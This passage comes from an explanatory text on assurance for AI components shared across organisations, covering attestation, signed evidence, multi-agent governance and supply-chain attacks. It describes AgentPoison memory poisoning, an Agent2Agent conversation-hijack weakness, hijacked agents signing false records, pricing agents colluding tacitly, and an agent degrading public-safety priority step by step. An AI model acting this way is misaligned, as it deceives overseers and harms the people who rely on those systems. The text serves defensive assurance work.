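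Laminator also depends on secure hardware. Researchers have extracted signing keys from protected environments, and an attacker with such a key could forge attestations. Even with secure hardware, an attestation guarantees, in the paper's words, "the computations done, not their correctness". If the measuring script counts late reports as successes, the hardware will sign the wrong score, so someone has to read the script before the carmaker approves it.

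A carmaker could use Laminator to check the supplier's score and Sentry to check the file in the car. The two systems compute fingerprints differently, so the same model would have a different fingerprint in each. The supplier would have to provide a signed record that links the two fingerprints.

### A signed report that misleads

Suppose the supplier sends the carmaker a signed report that model 9c41 completed 15,000 approaches without missing a stop sign. The signature is valid, but the report could still mislead the carmaker in several ways.

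| Question | What the carmaker finds | What answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity: did the supplier issue it? | Yes | The signature, if the key is secure |
| Integrity: has anyone changed it since? | No | The signature and fingerprint |
| Truth: did the tests go as described? | No: an engineer overlooked three missed signs | A second check of the recordings |
| Completeness: does it include all relevant results? | No: the supplier ran 20 tests and sent the best one | A record of every test, started before the results are known |
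| Relevance: does it apply to this car? | No: the test car had a 60-degree lens, and the carmaker's has a 90-degree lens | A comparison with the car and its operating context |

A supplier that reported only its best test would mislead the carmaker even if every signed report were true. A detector that narrowly fails to meet the limit has about a 5% chance of a clean test. If the supplier runs 20 such tests, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

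Hardware attestation would help if the engineer had copied the wrong total from a log, because the program would have calculated the total from the recorded results. It wouldn't help if the engineer had marked a missed sign as detected in those results, and it can't show that the supplier didn't run other tests on another machine. To prevent selective reporting, the carmaker and supplier can agree before the test starts on the route, the number of approaches and the rule for counting failures, and the carmaker can send someone to watch the test.

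### Showing confidential evidence to an assessor

The supplier may have good reasons to keep its training images and test logs from the carmaker, which might buy from a competitor next year. An independent assessor can examine them at the supplier's premises under a confidentiality agreement and give the carmaker only the findings. The findings should include the fingerprints of the model and datasets, so that the carmaker can check them against the file it received. They should also list any evidence the assessor requested but didn't get, as METR did after its review of Anthropic.

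Sometimes a supplier won't show its model even to the assessor, and the assessor doesn't want to share the test images in case the supplier trains the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both parties load their confidential material into protected hardware, which runs the test and signs the result. The signed result then goes into a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using passed.

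The same approach could help with hosted models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected environment. Microsoft publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. Checking the attestation against this policy gives a customer much better evidence of what is running than a version name does, because the supplier could point that name to another model. The customer still needs separate evidence about anything outside the protected environment, such as a database that the model searches.

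Some trust remains even when these methods work as intended. If the carmaker relies on an attested score from a confidential test, it has to trust that:

- the hardware's manufacturer has kept its signing keys safe and the protected environment has no serious flaw;
- whoever reviewed the measuring script understood what it does;
- whoever chose and labelled the test images did so competently;
- the assessor was independent and saw the evidence that mattered;
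- the supplier has not concealed other tests that the model failed.

The carmaker should record each of these in its case as an assumption, with the reasons for accepting it, and monitor it like the other assumptions. It can rely less on the supplier by running its own road tests of the installed detector. A long enough test without a miss would support the limit of one in 5,000 however the supplier had built the model, but it would probably not reveal poisoned training data, such as the images with the yellow square.

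## Systems shared by parties with different levels of trust

A carmaker that buys a model can choose the supplier and negotiate a contract, but it has less power over a system that several organisations run together. Suppose it moves its map of junctions to a service it shares with a rival carmaker, a mapping company and a city's road department. Each organisation runs AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. The agents add, move and delete stop signs on the map, and both carmakers' cars use the map as a backup to their own detectors.

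Road workers take down a stop sign and put up a temporary one 15 metres away. The city's agent deletes the old sign from the map, but nobody adds the new one. A car fails to detect the temporary sign and, with no stop sign on the map either, drives through the junction. An investigator could find that all six of the method's organisational assumptions had failed.

No single organisation is responsible for the claim that the map shows every stop sign, though each can show that it did its own job. The city deleted a sign that was no longer there, the mapping company published the deletion on time, and the carmaker's detector was within its limit of one miss in 5,000 approaches.

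Control is also divided among the companies. The carmaker wants every deletion to wait until a second source confirms it, but only the mapping company can make that change. The rival carmaker objects because outdated signs make its cars brake unnecessarily.

The rival's cars photographed the temporary sign two hours earlier, but that evidence is hidden because the rival treats its footage as a trade secret.

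The mapping company had also given its agent a new model the night before, so the carmaker's tests of the map service apply to the old model.

The mapping company accepts one wrong entry in 1,000, but the carmaker tolerates only one missed sign in 5,000. A map that meets the mapping company's standard could therefore have five times the error rate the carmaker allows for replacing the detector in low sun. The city also uses "removed" to mean that the post has gone, while the carmaker uses it to mean that drivers no longer have to stop.

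No reviewer has authority over the whole system. The carmaker's assessor can refuse to approve the car but can't inspect the city's agent or halt an update to the map.

| Violation | Visible sign | Available repair | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single owner | After a failure, every organisation shows that it followed its own procedure | Name an owner for each claim that others rely on | The owner may answer for things it can't change |
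| Divided control | A safety fix waits for another company's approval | Give each party the right to stop using the shared part, and a fallback when it does | Other parties' cars keep using the faulty part |
| Hidden evidence | A partner sends summaries but no raw records | Let an independent assessor see the records in confidence | The assessor can't ask for records nobody has mentioned |
| Changing configurations | Behaviour changes although the carmaker's own files haven't | Require notice of changes, and repeat the tests | Some changes happen in an emergency or without notice |
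| Conflicting definitions of acceptable | Two honest reports about the same day disagree | Agree on definitions and limits, with worked examples | The parties still have different priorities |
| No common reviewer | Every part has an approval and the whole has none | Set up a joint review with power to suspend the service | A member can leave, or lie outside the reviewer's jurisdiction |

### When a company's own records are not enough

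These repairs cost money, and organisations don't need them for every message they exchange. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) proposes a test for deciding when the repairs are needed. Both authors work for an AI subsidiary of China Mobile.

In one example, a company authorises its agent to renew a cloud service, and the agent sends a request to the cloud provider. The provider can see that the request came from the company's account, but it can't see the employee's instruction or the limits on the agent, or tell whether a tool or retrieved text changed the task. The company can send its log, but because it controls that log, the provider would still be relying on the company's word.

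Under the test, other parties must be able to check a claim without depending on the producer if three conditions hold:

1. The claim depends on evidence or authority in more than one trust domain.
2. Someone has to act on the claim without letting its producer control both the claim and the proof.
3. The parties must still be able to check or settle the claim after someone withdraws the authority, a service fails or records conflict.

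The renewal meets all three conditions. The company controls the authority, and the provider controls the record of what its own systems did. The provider has to decide whether to accept the request, and either side may dispute the bill later.

The claim that the agent obeyed the company's internal spending policy is different, because the company can check it against its own records. The test therefore doesn't require outside evidence. Li and Xia class an auditor who sees only part of an execution log as a borderline case, because the test's result depends on the purpose of the audit.

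The test directs effort to the claims that cross a boundary, but its third condition takes judgement because the analyst has to choose which failure to plan for. Li and Xia classified the examples themselves and didn't check whether independent analysts would agree.

### The trust-evidence envelope

For claims that meet the test, Li and Xia propose a **trust-evidence envelope**, a set of linked records about one action by an agent. It starts with a manifest that identifies the task, the parties and whoever will rely on the records. Nobody may edit the manifest, so a correction creates a new version. Each party then adds signed records of its own and cannot overwrite anyone else's. With invented details, the envelope for the renewal might contain:

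```
MANIFEST    Renewal 881, version 1: customer, provider, storage plan.
            The provider will rely on these records
AUTHORITY   Customer: the agent may renew the plan for up to $20,000
DECISION    Customer's policy system: request allowed
DECISION    Provider's policy system: request accepted
EXECUTION   Provider: plan renewed at 14:05 for $18,400
STATUS      Customer: authority withdrawn from 14:00, published at 14:10
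CHALLENGE   Customer: disputes the renewal and asks for a refund
```

An envelope can also include a disclosure view, a version for one particular reader that lists what the sender left out.

The provider can establish from these records that the customer's key signed the authority, that nobody has altered it since, and that it covered this plan at this price. If the status service keeps a reliable history, the provider can also show that the customer had not published the withdrawal by 14:05.

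The companies should have agreed beforehand when a withdrawal takes effect. If it takes effect on publication, the renewal stands and the customer has to pay. If it takes effect from the stated time, the provider has to undo the renewal. Under the second rule, a customer who regretted a purchase could backdate the withdrawal, so the provider should ask for evidence of the stated time from a source the customer doesn't control.

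The companies also need a rule for when the status service is down. The provider could refuse the request, hold it, or rely on a recent answer for a limited period. An answer ten minutes old may be good enough for a cheap renewal that the provider can easily reverse.

Suppose instead that the customer's log shows that its agent blocked the request, while the provider's log shows a renewal. The provider can check both signatures, whether the two records refer to the same request, and whether someone resent a copy of an earlier request. If these checks don't explain the conflict, Li and Xia propose that the provider record the claim as uncertain or pass it to whoever settles disputes under the agreement.

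No record in the envelope can show what the employee really wanted. If an attacker has taken over the customer's agent, the agent can sign a false account or leave out the instruction that changed its task. Li and Xia call this "evidence laundering", because a correct format and a valid signature can make a false account look trustworthy. The provider's records may expose part of the falsehood, but they can't show what happened inside the customer's systems.

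Li and Xia built no prototype and report no deployment or experiment, so nobody yet knows what the envelope would cost or how many false claims it would catch. They propose an evaluation in which testers fix the correct answers in advance and don't take them solely from the system under test. The tests would cover withdrawn authority, missing records and conflicting logs. The envelope combines existing methods for identity, signatures and provenance, and a company whose systems already link this information wouldn't need another service.

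### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

An Australian framework from August 2026 considers whole deployments instead of single actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, wrote it at the Gradient Institute for the country's industry department. They sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

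- Under **singular governance**, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them.
- Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules and use shared infrastructure, as sellers in an online marketplace do.
- In **open environments**, agents deal with strangers under no common authority.

The shared map belongs to the federated tier if all four organisations have agreed to its rules. The envelope is also most useful in that tier, because the parties have to agree in advance whose signatures and policies they accept. For strangers, the framework starts from the assumption that the other agent may be hostile.

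One of the framework's examples resembles the cloud renewal. A company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers. The negotiation takes several days, during which a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.

An envelope would help an arbitrator find out which limit applied, if the company had published the change. To prevent the purchase, someone has to check the limit again just before the agent commits. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes the same kind of check before a team releases software or manufactures a circuit board, but hasn't shown in production that it improves results. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period, because a buyer can't reverse a deal alone once the seller has acted on it.

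Harm can occur even when every individual record is in order. Sellers' pricing agents may each learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, and settle on high prices without communicating. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms other than language models. In markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36%. An envelope could show that a company had authorised each price change, but the pattern appears only in data from several sellers. The framework therefore calls for monitoring the whole marketplace and testing the participants' agents together.

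The framework covers a wider range of failures than the envelope, but in less detail. It lists possible controls without testing them. Few of the companies consulted for the framework were deliberately building systems of connected agents in mid-2026, so much of the evidence about how such agents fail comes from simulations.

### The postmark-mcp update

A shared system can also fail through a small component that nobody thought of as a partner. The software package postmark-mcp, available from the public JavaScript library npm, let AI agents send messages through the email company Postmark. In September 2025 it began to steal email. Koi, the security firm that discovered the theft, reports that 15 versions had worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address. Postmark had no part in the package, which imitated its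 official tool.

Suppose the mapping company's agent had used this package to send carmakers confidential reports of damaged signs. The company's assurance case includes the claim that only the named recipients can read the reports, supported by tests of version 1.0.15. An automatic update then makes the claim false, but the fingerprints of the agent's model and instructions still match because neither has changed, and every test email still arrives.

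The package's 15 clean versions were weak evidence that the next one would be safe. Even if they had been independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a malicious release would be about 18%. They weren't independent, because one person chose when to attack and may have published clean versions to win users' trust.

The package's record may also have been only two days long. Koi describes months of legitimate use and 1,500 downloads a week, but The Hacker News (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, with 1,643 downloads in total. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected by guessing that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in use. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) also puts the number in the hundreds, and that figure needs the same caution.

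Several controls could have helped the mapping company, but not all of the obvious ones:

- According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), using Postmark's genuine version from GitHub would have avoided the attack. Checking the publisher was therefore enough in this case.
- A signature from the package's developer would have been valid on the malicious version too, because the developer made the change.
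- Accepting only a file with an approved fingerprint would have kept version 1.0.15 in place. A reviewer comparing it with 1.0.16 would have had one new line to examine.
- Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers would probably have failed, because the copies went out as ordinary email. The company could have compared the recipients its agent requested with those in the email service's delivery log.

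The owner also needs a way to switch off a tool quickly. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. The developer deleted the package from npm, but Koi points out that this didn't remove the copies people had already installed.

Fixing the version works only for a tool the company runs itself. Lotfi and colleagues warn that the operator of a remote tool can replace the tool's definition after a customer approves it, and that many customers' programs never check the definition again. The customer then has to keep testing the tool's behaviour, as it would with a hosted model.

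### Careless, self-interested and hostile partners

The developer of postmark-mcp looked reliable until the attack. An assurance case is safer if it specifies what a partner could do without making the top claim false than if it relies on a judgement of the partner's character. For example, the case could address a message from another organisation saying that a stop sign is gone.

A careless partner makes mistakes but doesn't try to hide them. Its software might delete a sign that three cars failed to detect because a parked lorry was in the way. Shared definitions and random checks will catch many of these mistakes. If the carmaker visits 300 randomly chosen deletions and finds them all correct, the 95% upper bound on the partner's error rate for deletions is about 1%.

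A self-interested partner may cut corners when it pays to do so. Suppose the mapping company saves $2 each time it deletes a sign without the second confirmation it promised, and the carmaker inspects 2% of deletions. Skipping the confirmation stops being profitable only if the penalty is large enough:

```
chance of inspection × penalty  >  saving
0.02 × penalty                  >  $2
penalty                         >  $100 for each skipped confirmation
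```

The carmaker has to choose which deletions to inspect, and it needs the original photographs, because the company has a reason to send a flattering summary. The carmaker also has to be able to collect the penalty.

A hostile partner needs only one false deletion, at the junction of its choice. Inspecting 2% of deletions would miss it 98% of the time, and a penalty won't deter someone the carmaker can't identify. Requiring reports from three cars doesn't help against a Sybil attack, in which the attacker poses as all three. Reid and colleagues give the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88.

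Reputation is poor protection against such a partner, because an agent can behave well for months and then cheat when the stakes are highest. The carmaker needs to confirm that the sign is gone using a source the partner doesn't control, such as the carmaker's own survey vehicle. Until then, its cars should treat the deleted sign as still present, although this means they will sometimes stop unnecessarily at junctions where the sign really has gone.

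An attacker can also act through a careless partner by taking over its agent. The carmaker should therefore plan for hostile partners wherever one false message could contribute to a crash. Random checks are probably enough for a map layer that only shows parking spaces.

### Tenants of one model service

Organisations can affect one another's claims without exchanging messages. Customers of a hosted model, called tenants, often share its computers, stored data and capacity. Suppose both carmakers use one service to label photographs of unusual signs, and the model looks up similar photographs in a shared library before it answers.

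If the rival adds wrongly labelled photographs, the first carmaker may get wrong labels too, and its own data records would show nothing unusual. Lotfi and colleagues cite an attack called AgentPoison, which planted hidden triggers in an agent's memory or knowledge base but left its behaviour otherwise normal. The attack altered less than 0.1% of the memory or knowledge base, which would be fewer than 100 photographs in a library of 100,000.

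Permissions can cause similar trouble. Lotfi and colleagues describe a weakness in Agent2Agent, a widely used protocol for passing tasks between agents. Messages in one conversation share an identifier, but the protocol doesn't define who owns the conversation. Any authenticated user who obtains the identifier can join, read the history and plant material that affects later tasks. If the labelling service used the protocol without extra protection, the rival's valid account could be enough to defeat the first carmaker's claim that its photographs are confidential.

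Tenants also compete for capacity. In a hypothetical case from Lotfi and colleagues, an agent managing a 5G mobile network gradually lowers the priority of the part used for public safety. Each step passes its own check, but together the steps make the network miss a required recovery time. Similarly, a service can approve every tenant's requests individually and still be too slow in delivering a warning about a missing sign.

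Li and Xia point out that identifiers alone don't separate tenants. The service also has to enforce separate credentials, storage, processing and access to evidence. The carmaker should ask for the design that enforces this separation and for tests of it. An assessor could open two accounts, put an obviously false label in one and look for it in the other. The assessor could also load one account heavily and measure the delay in the other. These tests cover only the routes that someone thought to try, and the provider has to repeat them after relevant changes.

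Good separation between tenants makes errors harder to investigate. If the carmaker suspects that the rival's photographs caused an error, it can't look at them, and the rival would rightly object if the carmaker could. An independent assessor may need access to both tenants' records. All three companies have to agree to this access before an incident, because afterwards the rival may have a reason to refuse.

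### Certification, contracts or federated evidence

Organisations that share a system can collect and check evidence in three main ways. Under central certification, one body examines each participant and the others accept its findings. Under bilateral contracts, each pair of organisations agrees on what evidence to exchange. Under federated evidence, each participant issues signed records in a common format, and each relying party decides which records to accept.

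Cost depends heavily on the number of participants. If 20 organisations all deal with one another, they need 190 bilateral contracts (20 × 19 ÷ 2). A certifier would carry out 20 examinations, and a federation would need 20 connections to the common system.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Who gains power | What happens to liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central certification | Thorough examinations, repeated after changes | The certifier | The certifier's responsibility for a mistake may be unclear |
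| Bilateral contracts | Negotiation and checking for every pair | The larger company in each pair | The two parties can divide losses between themselves |
| Federated evidence | Common definitions, record-keeping and staff who can check records | Whoever sets the format and rules | Records help to show what happened but don't determine who pays |

Central certification suits a claim that many customers need in the same form, such as the claim that tenants are kept separate, but one mistake can mislead all of them. Li and Xia warn that when one operator holds the policies, identities and activity records, its failure can halt unrelated services and its records can be used for surveillance.

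Brundage and colleagues propose two safeguards for audits of AI companies that would help here. An audit finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it stops being true. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could also withdraw an auditor's accreditation, under standards that the government approves. This nonprofit would make certification more trustworthy, but it would be another central authority that someone has to fund and oversee.

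Bilateral contracts suit a few partners with unusual needs. The carmaker and the mapping company could agree on confirmation of deletions, inspection rights and penalties. But a small city may have to accept whatever terms a large cloud provider offers. Each contract also covers only the two parties that sign it, so the carmaker's contract with the mapping company gives the carmaker no right to see the city's logs.

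Federated evidence avoids a single judge and suits organisations that deal with one another often. Reid and colleagues mention two early examples. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. These examples show that competitors can share evidence for a narrow purpose, but both rely on an established network to bring the participants together, so federation doesn't remove the concentration of power.

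Li and Xia note that, under federation, the organisation that pays to produce evidence may not be the one that benefits from it, and that smaller organisations may be unable to check the evidence they receive. Reid and colleagues add that large vendors may adopt incompatible standards.

A mixture of arrangements would suit the shared map best. An independent body could certify that the hosted model keeps its tenants apart, so that each tenant wouldn't have to inspect it separately. A contract between the carmaker and the mapping company could cover the carmaker's particular needs, and all four organisations could use a common format for signed records of changes to signs. The joint review still needs the power to suspend the map so that it can act on the evidence.

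None of these arrangements settles who pays after a crash. Li and Xia accept that their envelope has no legal effect by itself, so a court or arbitrator still has to decide who was at fault. A contract can divide the loss between companies, but it doesn't bind a pedestrian injured at the junction, who never signed it. If the crash costs $5 million and the mapping company's contract limits its liability to $200,000, the carmaker could be left with $4.8 million even if the mapping company was entirely to blame.

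The accountable owner should compare such limits with the possible loss before relying on a partner's claim. It may be able to negotiate a higher limit or buy insurance. Neither makes the junction safer, so if the evidence for the map is too weak, the carmaker has to support the car's safety without relying on the map or keep the car off those roads.
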